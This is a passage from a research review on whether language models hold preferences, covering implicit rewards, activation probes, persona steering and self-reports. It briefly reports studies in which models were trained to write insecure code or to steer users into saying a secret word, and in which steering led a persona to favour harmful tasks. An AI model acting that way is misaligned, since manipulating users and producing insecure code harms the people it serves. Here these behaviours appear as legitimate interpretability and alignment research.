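The formula also shows that the 80% in the two-task experiment reveals little by itself about what training rewarded. With $\beta$ again at 0.5, if the reference model picked the vaccine task 50% of the time, training must have rewarded it by 0.69 more than the washing machine task. If the reference model already picked it 80% of the time, training rewarded the two equally. If the reference model picked it 95% of the time, training rewarded the washing machine task by 0.78 more. The utility gap that Buchanan and Foster would read from the trained model's logits is 1.39 in all three cases. An observer who knows the reference model's probabilities but not $\beta$ can still tell which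 task training favoured, but not by how much.

### Where the formula stops working

This assumes that training reached the best policy. If it stopped early, when the rewarded response had risen from 50% to only 70%, the formula would give a reward difference of 0.42 instead of 1. Training also doesn't always make the responses it should reinforce more likely, according to several studies cited in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026).

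Length causes another problem, since a long response's log ratio is a sum over many tokens. *LaSeR* (2025) compares a reasoning model with its base model on 32 attempts at one competition maths problem. Longer attempts tended to have higher implicit rewards. Wrong solutions to such problems are generally longer than right ones, so the implicit reward is a poor guide to which attempts are correct, even if training rewarded correctness.

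Researchers may also lack access to the reference model. Companies that sell access to a model seldom release the version from before its reinforcement learning, so Wang and colleagues couldn't trace the aversion to tedious work. Having an early version may not be enough, because post-training often has several stages. If each stage started from the previous stage's result and reached its optimum, comparing the last model with the first would give the combined reward $r_1/\beta_1 + r_2/\beta_2 + \dots$, but wouldn't show what each stage contributed.

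The most basic limit is that any policy is the best one for some reward of this form. Suppose a developer trains a model to imitate a novelist, using only her books and no reward. If we define the reward of each response as $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the model is exactly the policy that maximises that reward minus the penalty. The same is true of a model whose weights someone has changed at random, provided the reference model gives some probability to everything the new model can produce. This is a special case of the general problem that many rewards fit one behaviour. Knowing the training method narrows down the possible rewards, but the formula can't confirm which method was used.

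The formula also doesn't show that the network stores a reward. Calculating the implicit reward requires both the trained network and the reference network, and the reference network isn't running when the trained one answers a question. The trained network could have learnt to compute something like $r$ internally, but its output probabilities would be the same if it hadn't.

### Rewards from probabilities alone

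Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) do without the reference model in *Generalist Reward Models*. They treat the text a model learned from as the work of experts, who picked each token by a softmax rule according to how much reward it would eventually bring. On this assumption, the logits of a model trained to predict that text are estimates of long-run reward, and some algebra gives the reward for each single token. Added up over a whole response, the token rewards come to

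$$\hat r(x,y) = \alpha \ln \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

where $\alpha$ plays the part of a temperature and $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. So the method ranks responses to a prompt by how likely the model is to produce them.

For responses of equal length, this is equivalent to using Rafailov and colleagues' formula with a reference model that assigns every response the same probability. In the example that started from 10%, it would rank the unrewarded response higher. However, Li and colleagues have a different goal, which is to recover what the writers of the training text were aiming at. Their approach treats common text as good text, which is a generous assumption about text from the internet. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists near-optimal experts among the assumptions behind the result, and Li and colleagues warn that training on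 such a reward could amplify a model's biases.

They also accept that nobody could recover the experts' true reward, even with perfect knowledge of how the experts write. They prove that the inferred reward ranks pairs of responses nearly as the true one would, as long as the model's probabilities are close enough to the experts'. This requirement is strict. With $\alpha$ at 1 and 500-token responses, the guarantee is vacuous unless every token's log-probability is within 0.004 of the experts'.

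The method still did well in its first tests. Using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, it picked the better of two responses 70.2% of the time on the RM-Bench benchmark. The best of the specially trained reward models scored 70.1%. Asking the same model whether a response was correct, and using its probability of answering "Yes" as the score, gave 64.6%. But the model had already been instruction-tuned, so some of the method's success may come from what post-training taught the model about good answers rather than from next-token prediction on expert text.

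The inferred reward also depended heavily on the prompt. The method picked the right response in 76.9% of academic test cases when the instructions called for academic answers, but in only 30.4%, well below chance, when they called for entertainment. This is useful for a developer who wants an adjustable judge, but it means the method doesn't find one fixed set of values in the network.

Zhou and Li (2026) gave the probability method a harder test in *RMGAP*. Li was also the first author of the original study. They had language models write four responses in different styles for each of 1,097 questions, then reword each question so that only one style suited it, for example by asking for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or for an explanation aimed at teenagers. The probability method, which relies on how likely the model is to write each response, scored 61.3%. The "Yes" method,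 which asks the model to judge the responses, scored 66.8% on the same Qwen model, and the best trained reward model scored 70.0%.

When Zhou and Li compared two models from the Tulu 3 family on the same test, DPO's implicit reward picked the right response 55.4% of the time, while an ordinary reward model did so 62.7% of the time. This doesn't show how faithfully the implicit reward reflects its own training data, because the test used new preferences about style. One likely reason for the gap is that a response's probability depends on its exact wording, so two equally good answers can have vastly different probabilities.

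Li and colleagues then trained a mathematics model with its own inferred reward, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. The training formula suggests that such training makes likely answers even more likely. If the reward is the log of the reference probability and $\beta$ is 1, the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \times \pi_{\text{ref}}$, so an answer with an 80% probability rises to 94%, as it does in a single draw at half the temperature. This helps in mathematics when the most likely answer is usually right. In open-ended writing, rewards based on a model's confidence push it towards common, formulaic text, according to *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026).

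### Samples that drift towards an ideal

The best policy depends on both how common a response was before training and how highly the reward model scored it. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) propose a similar mixture as a general account of how language models choose among possibilities. They argue that a model's samples reflect both what is typical and what is ideal, as do the first examples that come to people's minds.

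Their cleanest experiment uses an invented hobby called "glubbing". They showed GPT-4 the hours 100 people had spent on it, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45, and a grade for each person. In one version more hours earned better grades, in another fewer hours did, and in a control the best grades went to people near the average. They then asked GPT-4 for a sample number of hours, repeating each version 100 times.

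| Best grades go to | Average GPT-4 reported | Mean of its samples |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.9 | 46.7 |
| Fewer hours | 45.0 | 36.5 |
| Hours near the average | 45.0 | 45.0 |

GPT-4 could work out the average in every version, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain the drift. But the drift fits the training formula only loosely. If the grades acted as a reward that rose or fell steadily with the hours, the formula would move the mean equally far in both directions, but GPT-4's samples moved 1.8 hours one way and 8.5 the other. The control rules out a general bias towards low numbers. More importantly, nobody had trained GPT-4 to value glubbing. The grades appeared only in the prompt, so a model's samples can shift towards what is described as good even if training never rewarded that shift.

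Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested 500 real quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. They asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and the plain number in separate conversations. The plain number fell on the ideal side of the average in 304 of the 444 usable cases (68%). When GPT-4 played a doctor estimating recovery times, its estimate fell on the ideal side for 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, and the ideal was usually a faster recovery.

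This evidence is weaker than it looks. A few people watch television all day, which pulls the average above what most people watch. The typical amount and the ideal amount are therefore both below the average, and a model's below-average answer could reflect either one. Recovery times are probably skewed in the same way. The glubbing experiment avoids this problem because its bell curve is symmetrical.

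For the real quantities, the chat-trained version drifted more often than the base version in all five pairs of Llama models compared, by 3 to 11 percentage points. But four of the five base models already drifted significantly, and the base Llama 3 70B did so in 73% of cases. Most of the drift was therefore present before post-training. Someone who saw only the chat model might attribute all of its drift to the developer's rewards, when those rewards could explain only the increase over the base model.

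Post-training can also distort how often a model gives each answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models can state the right probabilities for a set of answers but fail to reproduce them when sampled repeatedly, and traces the failure to post-training. The training formula suggests a possible explanation. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward difference of 1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000, so a model could give one answer nearly every time because of a modest difference in reward and a low penalty. A rate close to 100% is therefore weak evidence of a strong preference.

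### Choices that form a chain

If a single request for a sample gives a distorted picture, an experimenter can build up the picture from many small choices instead. Sanborn and Griffiths introduced a way to do this with people in 2007. The chooser compares a current option with a new one, and the winner becomes the current option for the next round, when another challenger appears. The sequence of winners is a Markov chain, because each step depends only on the current option. (Nottingham uses Markov chains to describe a model's own behaviour, whereas here the experimenter builds the chain and the model supplies the choices.)

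The method rests on two assumptions. The experimenter must be as likely to propose $x'$ when the current option is $x$ as the other way round, and the chooser must accept the challenger with probability

$$A(x' \mid x) = \frac{p(x')}{p(x') + p(x)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with $p = e^u$. If the chain visits each option in proportion to $p$, moves from $x$ to $x'$ happen at a rate proportional to

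$$p(x)\,A(x' \mid x) = \frac{p(x)\,p(x')}{p(x') + p(x)}$$

Swapping $x$ and $x'$ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so moves in the two directions are equally frequent and the visiting rates stay constant. If the proposals can eventually reach every option, the chain settles into these rates wherever it starts.

Suppose a model picks the vaccine task over the washing machine task with odds of four to one, and the washing machine task over sorting words with odds of two to one. The strengths are then in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. In the long run, the chain will spend about 73% of its time on vaccines, 18% on the washing machine and 9% on sorting, and the logarithms of these shares are the utilities, up to a constant. With only three tasks, it would be easier to ask about every pair, but the chain is useful when there are far too many options to list, because it soon moves away from those the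 model rarely prefers.

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) used this method in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* to find which colours GPT-4 associates with six objects, including strawberries and eggshells. They described colours by hue, saturation and lightness, which gives more than 3.6 million possibilities. They showed GPT-4 two colours at a time, in random order, and it chose the better match. Most new colours were close to the one GPT-4 had last chosen, but one in ten could come from anywhere in the colour range, which kept the chain of choices from getting stuck. The researchers ran four chains of 500 choices for each object.

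They compared the results with colours that people had produced for the same objects. For four of the six objects, the chain matched the human distribution better than three other methods, including directly asking GPT-4 for a colour. The match was still poor, with distances between 0.81 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Part of that distance comes from spreading 500 choices over 1,800 bins, because even two samples from the same distribution would be some distance apart.

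The procedure would be the same if the question were about a preference, such as "Which task would you rather do?", instead of about matching a colour to a strawberry. It would also have the familiar problems with forced choices. A bias towards the first option would still shrink the gaps between options, and if a model always picked its favourite, its choices would still show nothing about the size of those gaps. Cycles are worse, because the visiting rates don't show them. If a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each, the chain visits all three equally often, as it would if the model were indifferent. To detect the cycle, the experimenter would have to notice that the chain goes round in one direction more than the other.

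Even a well-behaved chain recovers only the trained model's choices, which reflect both its earlier tendencies and what training rewarded. To separate the two, the experimenter could run a second chain on the reference model and compare how often the chains visit each option. If the reference model is a base model, though, it may not reliably answer "A" or "B", which would make the comparison impossible.

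## Is there a representation of utility inside the network?

Output probabilities can't show whether a network computes a value for each option, so researchers have to look at the activations instead. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, look for an internal quantity that meets three conditions:

- It predicts what the model chooses, including among options that played no part in finding it.
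- It changes when the model's evaluation of an option changes, even if the option stays the same.
- Altering it alters the choice.

They call such a quantity an evaluative representation. A system can represent an ice cream as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation, and a probe that predicts choices might be using either. Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* why the third condition matters: information that a researcher can extract from a network may play no part in its decision. A failed search also doesn't show that the information is absent, since a different method might have found it.

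### Reading utilities from activations

Mazeika and colleagues used linear probes to predict the utility of each outcome in three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The predicted utilities matched the smallest model's choices little better than chance, but they matched the largest model's choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to those choices. Part of this trend may arise because small models' choices fit a single scale less well, which leaves a probe less to predict.

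Even in the largest model, the probe could be responding to an outcome's topic, for example by associating words like "asteroid" with low utilities and words like "cure" with high ones. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) shows how much a probe can predict from words alone. He replaced language models' activations with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers based on which words appear near each other in ordinary text, and averaged them over each passage. Probes on these averages matched stories to the correct one of twelve emotions 41–51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, although the stories never named the emotion. They also explained about half of the variation in places' latitude and longitude from the place names alone. Probes on Llama-2 explained nearly 90%, so the network adds information, but accurate predictions don't by themselves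 show that the network has computed the quantity being predicted.

Gilg and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a baseline that uses only the text. They collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to ChatGPT, competition maths problems and harmful requests. Two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B, chose which of two tasks to do. From these choices, the researchers fitted a utility to each task. They then showed each model one task at a time and fitted a probe to its activations just after the end of the request. The table gives the correlation between the probe's predictions and the fitted utilities.

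| Model | Tasks left out of the fitting | Topics left out of the fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.94 | 0.87 |

A correlation of 0.87 means that the probe accounts for about three quarters of the variation in utility. As a baseline, the researchers fitted a second probe to predict the same utilities from the output of a text encoder, a separate network that turns a text into numbers summarising its content. This second probe did worse for both models, and the gap was wider on new topics. The encoder is a harder baseline to beat than static word vectors because it is a large network that may itself carry some information about which tasks are appealing.

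The probe on Gemma wasn't mainly detecting harmful requests either. A tenth of the tasks came from a collection of harmful prompts. When the researchers refitted the probe without them, its new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the old one, where 1 means identical directions.

### When the evaluation changes

To test the second condition, Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks fixed and changed the instructions that came before them. The models chose tasks about cheese more often after "You adore cheese" and less often after "You hate cheese", and the probe's scores for those tasks shifted too. The two shifts had a correlation of about 0.95. In a harder version, the researchers told the model that it loved cheese but found maths tedious, and the task was a maths problem about cheese. These instructions don't determine whether the model should prefer the task, but the correlation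 was still 0.88.

A probe could pass these tests by detecting that the prompt praises cheese and the task mentions it, without tracking an evaluation. A better test uses an "evil" persona, Damien Kross, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, wrote a compliant reply to each, and applied the probe at the end of the reply. The table shows the probe's average score for the harmful requests minus its average for the harmless ones.

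| | Default Assistant | Kross |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

When Gemma played Kross, the harmful versions scored higher. The text encoder processed the same conversations, including the description of Kross, but its probe still scored the harmless versions higher. Another persona, an AI called Aura that believes it has experiences, narrowed the gap in Gemma without reversing it, so adding a persona doesn't always reverse the scores.

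The table makes the reversal look more general than it is. It appeared only in Gemma, at the end of the reply. At the end of the request in Gemma, and at both points in Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero but didn't cross it. The text encoder's scores could also reverse in other cases. For example, instructing the model to lie changed whether the encoder's probe scored true or false statements higher. Gemma therefore meets the second condition fairly convincingly, but the evidence for Qwen comes mostly from prompts like the one about cheese.

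### Changing the choice

Gilg and colleagues then tested whether Gemma uses the direction they had found. While Gemma read a pair of tasks, they added the direction to its layer 23 activations (of 62 layers) at the words of one task and subtracted it at the words of the other. The added vector was at most 6% as long as a typical activation vector. When it was at full strength, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99% of the time, and reversing the signs reduced this to about 1%. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

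They chose the 6% limit after seeing the results, and some of the 150 pairs contained a task they had used to choose the layer. Neither problem could plausibly produce a change from 1% to 99%.

Steering only one task had about half the effect. For pairs of harmless tasks, lowering one task's score could make Gemma reject it every time, but raising the score made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose it. If the choice depended only on the gap between the two values, raising a value should matter as much as lowering it by the same amount. Gilg and colleagues suggest that the Assistant already values most harmless tasks so highly that there is little room for an increase. That would also explain why raising a harmless task's score worked much better when Gemma was playing Kross, who dislikes such tasks.

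Removing the direction had almost no effect. When the researchers deleted it from the activations at every token, even at layer 23, Gemma made the same choice in 98–99% of pairs. Deleting a random direction changed between 3% and 25% of choices. The researchers think the simplest explanation is that the choice draws on many directions and doesn't need this one. They also consider that a single direction out of 5,376 may be too small a part of the activations to matter, but then deleting a random one shouldn't have mattered either. Gemma doesn't seem to store a task's value only in this direction.

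In another experiment, the researchers gave Gemma the same two tasks in both orders and copied its activations at the end of the request from one run into the other. Copying a single layer reversed Gemma's choice more than half the time at layers 28 to 34, but almost never did so at layers up to 24 or from 35 on. Steering on the words of the tasks worked best earlier, at layers 17 to 26. So Gemma may evaluate each task while reading it, settle on a choice at the end of the request, and then write the answer.

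The copied activations seem to carry information about both which position to choose and which task Gemma preferred. When the researchers copied all the layers at once, the choice reversed 84% of the time if the receiving prompt contained the same tasks, and 31% of the time if it contained two unrelated ones. The 31% must come from something like "pick the second option", since the preferred task was not in that prompt. The rest of the effect depends on which task Gemma had preferred.

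Qwen's utilities were easier to predict than Gemma's, but in a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering moved its choices by only about six percentage points. Much stronger steering didn't reliably increase the effect. Qwen may be harder to influence with a single vector because each token passes through only some of its parts. Following Sion, we can't infer from the accurate probe that Qwen uses the direction, or from the weak steering effect that it has no evaluative representation. For now, only Gemma meets the third condition.

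### Emotions and hidden valence

Researchers at Anthropic have approached the question through emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions. They found a direction for each emotion by comparing the model's activations on stories about that emotion with its activations on the other stories. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) says that these directions both predict and influence the model's preferences. Barenholtz argues that the stories' vocabulary could explain much of why the emotions can be detected, but accepts that this objection doesn't apply to the steering results.

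Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports correlations between how strongly the emotion directions were active for different tasks and how highly the model ranked those tasks. Tasks that activated "awestruck" tended to rank high (0.50), and tasks that activated "indifferent" tended to rank low (−0.61). When the model was asked which task would be most helpful, the strongest positive correlation was with "desperate" (0.48), probably because help matters most to desperate users. If so, that direction reflects the user's state rather than the model's evaluation of the task. Because these results are correlations, they can't show which emotions affect the model's choices.

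Berg and Kaiser tested whether an evaluation can influence a model's choice without leaving any trace in the text. They had models write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". Each model then reread the finished text, and they steered it during the passages about one of the zones. They steered along a direction that represents valence, or how good or bad a state is. They found this direction by comparing activations on passages about states like contentment and relief with activations on passages about states like distress and dread. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

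The text was the same in every condition. Only the cache differed, which stores the results of a network's earlier computations for use as it writes. In five of the seven open-weight models, steering in the positive direction made the model more likely to choose that zone, and stronger steering had a larger effect. The effect reversed when the researchers asked which zone to avoid, so the steering didn't just make the model more likely to name the zone. Gilg and colleagues' experiments don't fully rule out that possibility for their own direction.

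This is close to a value that a network stores and later uses, although the researchers put it there and it lasts only as long as the conversation. It may not be what Gilg and colleagues found, because Gemma-3-27B, which they steered easily, was one of the two models without a robust effect here.

Berg and Kaiser could see when the effect appeared in OLMo-2-32B because its developers released versions of the model from several stages of training. The effect was nearly absent after pretraining and grew mainly during direct preference optimisation. The valence direction hardly changed between stages, so direct preference optimisation seems to have linked the model's choices to a representation that was already there.

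### Whose preferences are they?

Berg and Kaiser also changed who visited the zones. In one version, the passages described visits by a woman, Maya, and steering on her visits moved the model's choice about as much as steering on the model's own visits. The model also expected a third person, Sam, to prefer the same zone, although he had never been to either. The steering seems to have made the model treat the zone as a good place for anyone, not just a place it had enjoyed.

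Gilg and colleagues also asked whether the preferences they measured in Gemma belong to the network or to the character it plays. They compared the default Assistant with six personas created by descriptions in the prompt: Aura, Kross, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian and a slacker. They fitted separate utilities to each persona's choices, then applied the probe they had fitted on the Assistant to the other six.

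The probe fitted to the Assistant predicted the utilities of all six other personas better than the Assistant's own utilities did, which suggests that it does more than predict what the Assistant would choose. Kross is the clearest case. His utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, but +0.24 with the probe's predictions from Gemma's activations while Gemma played him. The same pattern held for all 42 ways of fitting a probe to one persona and applying it to another.

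Steering along the Assistant's direction also worked on the six other personas, moving the rate at which they chose a task from about 5% to 95% on average. Boosting a harmless task made Kross choose it over the harmful one. This is evidence against the direction representing willingness to obey the persona prompt, since the boost would then have pushed Kross towards the harmful task.

A single mechanism can carry different values if the persona affects the scores but not how the network uses them. If $h(t, p)$ stands for the activations that task $t$ produces under persona $p$, the probe's score is

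$$\text{score}(t, p) = w \cdot h(t, p) + b$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ are the same for every persona, while the activations differ. Suppose they produce these scores:

| Task | Assistant | Kross |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how vaccines work | 2 | −1 |
| Write a threatening message | −3 | 2 |

A later part of the network can pick the task with the higher score without any information about which persona is active. The Assistant then explains vaccines and Kross writes the threat. If a researcher adds 4 to Kross's score for the vaccine task, that task scores 3 and the threat scores 2, so Kross explains vaccines. If the researcher instead adds 6 to the Assistant's score for the threat, the threat scores 3 and the vaccine task scores 2, so the Assistant writes the threat. The same direction can therefore be used to steer both personas, even though they have opposite preferences.

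Two of Gilg's co-authors, Beckmann and Butlin (2026), suggest something similar for personas in general in *Where is the Mind?* They propose that personas largely share the same circuitry, and that a persona's own direction in activation space adjusts how that circuitry operates. *Many Are My Names* (2026) offers some support that doesn't involve preferences. It identifies features of tone and subject matter that four role-play personas share with the Assistant, and reports that steering with most of them affects the Assistant's output consistently.

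However, personas share this representation only partly. When Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to one persona, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with that persona's utilities, but 0.43 with another persona's (leaving out the Assistant). Fitting a probe to four personas instead of one, with the same total number of tasks, raised the average correlation for a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. This suggests that the representation has a common component, but that data from a single persona mix it with that persona's particular tastes.

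Probe transfer is also less certain when the persona comes from training rather than a prompt. A probe fitted to an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model carried over to eleven versions trained to play other characters. But when Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, probes showed almost no transfer in either direction, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. Larger models may keep their personas' preferences more separate, or this kind of training may build new preferences instead of adjusting old ones.

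Some people think of all personas as masks worn by a single underlying agent, nicknamed the "shoggoth". If that agent's preferences resembled the Assistant's, a probe's predictions might be biased towards the Assistant's preferences whichever persona was active. Gilg and colleagues tested for this bias, controlling for both the persona the probe was fitted to and the one it was applied to. The predictions somewhat resembled the Assistant's preferences, but they resembled the mathematician's slightly more, and Aura's and the strategist's about as much. Gilg and colleagues conclude that there is no clear set of preferences independent of persona.

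This is good evidence against a hidden Assistant beneath Gemma's other characters, but weaker evidence against hidden agents in general, because the test could only detect preferences that resemble those of one of the seven personas.

### The model's preferences or people's?

A probe fitted to a model's choices might be detecting what the model has learned about people's tastes. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) shows that activations carry some of this information. The study used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a "looped" transformer that runs the same layers four times for each token. The model read pairs of replies to the same request but was not asked which it preferred. A linear probe on its activations picked the reply that a person had preferred in 61.5% of pairs.

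General human tastes can't explain the result for Kross, since most people don't prefer threats to lessons about vaccines. But the scores could still be Gemma's prediction of what a character like Kross would choose. Steering wouldn't rule this out, because changing such a prediction would also change the choice. Whether Kross's preferences are distinct from the network's prediction of them depends partly on what a preference is.

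Kirin's study also shows that mistakes in preparing data can distort probe results. Its first version reported 84.5% accuracy for the linear probe, which was far too high because the test included material derived from the same pairs of replies as the training data. A second version corrected this and reported about 56%, which was too low because long conversations had lost their endings, where the two replies differ. This made 7.7% of the test pairs identical, and they counted as errors. The current figure is about 61%.

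A more complex classifier in the same study mostly learned to favour the first reply, a bias also seen in forced choices. The original test always put the preferred reply first, and the classifier picked it 95% of the time. When Kirin swapped the order, its accuracy fell to 19%. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was 65%.

Gilg and colleagues guarded against both errors that inflated Kirin's results. They tested their probes on separate tasks, with utilities from a separate round of choices, and randomised the order of the options. Their correlations are therefore unlikely to collapse as Kirin's did, but they have been measured in only a few models so far.

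### Computed evaluations and stored utilities

Even an accurate probe can't show that a network gives each option a single score. A linear probe gives the same answer whether it scores each reply and subtracts the scores, or subtracts the activations and then scores the difference. Kirin first took probe results as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between two replies, but later withdrew this conclusion.

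The same problem affects the results for Gemma. If Gemma compares tasks feature by feature, without scoring either one, a researcher could still fit a probe that adds up the features into a score. Steering along the probe's direction would still change Gemma's choice, because it would change the features. So the experiments show that Gemma's activations contain enough information to score each task and that changing them changes what it picks, but not that Gemma computes a score before choosing.

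If Gemma does compute such a score, it works out the score for each task in context rather than looking it up in a fixed list. The score depends on the persona and on details such as whether the preceding text describes Gemma as adoring cheese. The network would therefore store a way of evaluating tasks, which could give a different ranking in every conversation.

The stored-utility account can allow for this if each context has its own utilities. Within a context, though, a task's value should stay the same whatever the alternative. Gilg and colleagues fitted their probe to tasks shown one at a time, which leaves this untested. A direct test would pair the vaccine task with hundreds of others and check whether its score stays constant. If the score changed with the alternative, it would be part of a comparison rather than a utility.

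Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, raise a more general objection. Researchers who look for beliefs or desires inside a network usually start with a list of what such a state should do, then look for an internal state that fits. Friedman and Duede argue that different kinds of state can fit the same list. For example, a lawyer may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial without believing it. Her assumption guides her behaviour and fits with the rest of her case, much as a belief would. To tell whether she believes it, we would have to see what she does when the context or the stakes change. They think the same is true of desires, so even perfect access to a network's internals might not show whether it has any.

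They compare this with the study of weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings through electric fields. Biologists had mapped in detail how the fish respond to signals that cover the whole body. They learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals are mostly communication between fish, and that prey produce much more localised ones. They then tested localised signals and found a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

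The objection is weaker against Gilg and colleagues than against a study that uses only a probe, because they fitted their utilities to choices, changed the persona to see whether the scores changed too, and judged the steering by what Gemma then chose. Behaviour alone isn't enough either, since many combinations of goals and mistakes can produce the same behaviour. But Friedman and Duede are right that the range of behaviour matters, and nearly all of the evidence about Gemma's direction comes from choices between two tasks.

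In Zhou and Ackerman's essay competitions, models wrote no better for a prize they ranked highly than for one they ranked low. A researcher could broaden the steering test by repeating this experiment with Gemma and adding the preference direction at the words that describe the prize. If the essays improved, the evaluation that guides Gemma's choices could also motivate its work, and the original result might mean only that models don't normally evaluate the prize while they write. If the essays stayed the same, even though Gemma chose the steered prize in every direct comparison, the direction would look more like a means of choosing between options than a desire for any of them.

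## Can a model report the preferences that drive its choices?

Asking Gemma why it picked the vaccine task would be much easier than steering its activations, but it would be hard to tell whether the answer was right. If a model's stated reason for picking an apartment is that it is quiet, the quiet may have affected the choice, or the model may have given the reason most people would give. Studies of ordinary models check such statements against the model's other choices, but this shows only whether the two agree, and common sense could produce both.

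Researchers can avoid this problem by training a preference into the model. They pick the preference at random, train the model on example choices that follow it, and then ask the model what it prefers. They know the right answer, and common sense doesn't help the model guess it.

### Reporting random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom faced one kind of decision. Macbeth was choosing a condo, for example, and Thor a refrigerator. The options always differed in five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100. If $o_i$ is the value of attribute $i$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the character picks the option with the higher total:

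$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i$$

Here is one choice with invented weights:

| Attribute | Macbeth's weight | Condo A | Condo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 40 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Ceiling height | −80 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Natural light | 100 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Quiet | 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Walkability | −30 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Total | | 7 | 37 |

Macbeth picks B, although most people would consider A better on every attribute. A model that relied on common sense to report his weights would get the signs wrong for ceiling height and walkability. Inferring the relative sizes of the weights takes many choices, because a single choice reveals little about them.

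Plunkett and colleagues trained the models on 50 choices per character, without stating the weights. They then had the models make new choices, each in a fresh conversation, and used these to estimate the weights the models were using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In other conversations, they showed the models two options and asked how heavily the models were weighting each attribute, but didn't let them state a choice, so the models couldn't work out their weights from their own answers.

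The table gives the correlation between the weights that the models reported and the weights that the trained models used.

| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not trained on the choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained to report accurately | 0.74 | 0.75 |

A correlation of 0.54 is far better than guessing, but it means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights. Some of the shortfall may be due to estimation error, since 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, so even a perfect report would not match the estimates exactly. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in a study of people is about 0.80.

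For the last row, they trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half, so the models can't just have memorised the answers. The training also improved reports about 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers hadn't specified, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because a model's choices for Valjean come from its general knowledge, and its report might come from there too. The training may partly have taught the models to express that knowledge in numbers. Plunkett and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement extends beyond choices between options with several attributes.

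### Tendencies that training never named

Plunkett and colleagues adapted their method from *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), in which Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models on examples of broader tendencies. Some models learned to take risky gambles and others to write insecure code. The training examples never described these tendencies, but the models could describe them afterwards, with statements such as "The code I write is insecure". In a third setting, a model learned to steer a conversation to get the user to say a secret word, such as "ring".

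In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated all three experiments on open models. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, in a single layer rather than retraining the whole network. The models described their tendency correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 85% of answers about code, and 56% or 66% of answers about the secret word, depending on the word. Steering the models with one fixed vector instead of an adapter worked about as well.

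The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and each had little effect on answers about the other tendency. These reports therefore don't seem to come from a general ability of the model to inspect its own tendencies. A vector that makes a model favour risk may also just make "risk" a more likely answer when someone asks the model about itself.

### Does a model know itself better than others do?

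A model's report about itself doesn't require special access to its own network if another model could give the same report from the same evidence. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for such access by comparing how well a model predicts its own behavior with how well another model predicts it. They asked Llama 3.1 70B questions such as what the second character of its response to a prompt would be. They trained it on many correct answers, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was the target, it predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama.

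Binder and colleagues then trained GPT-4o further to change its behaviour. Although this training included no questions about the model, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

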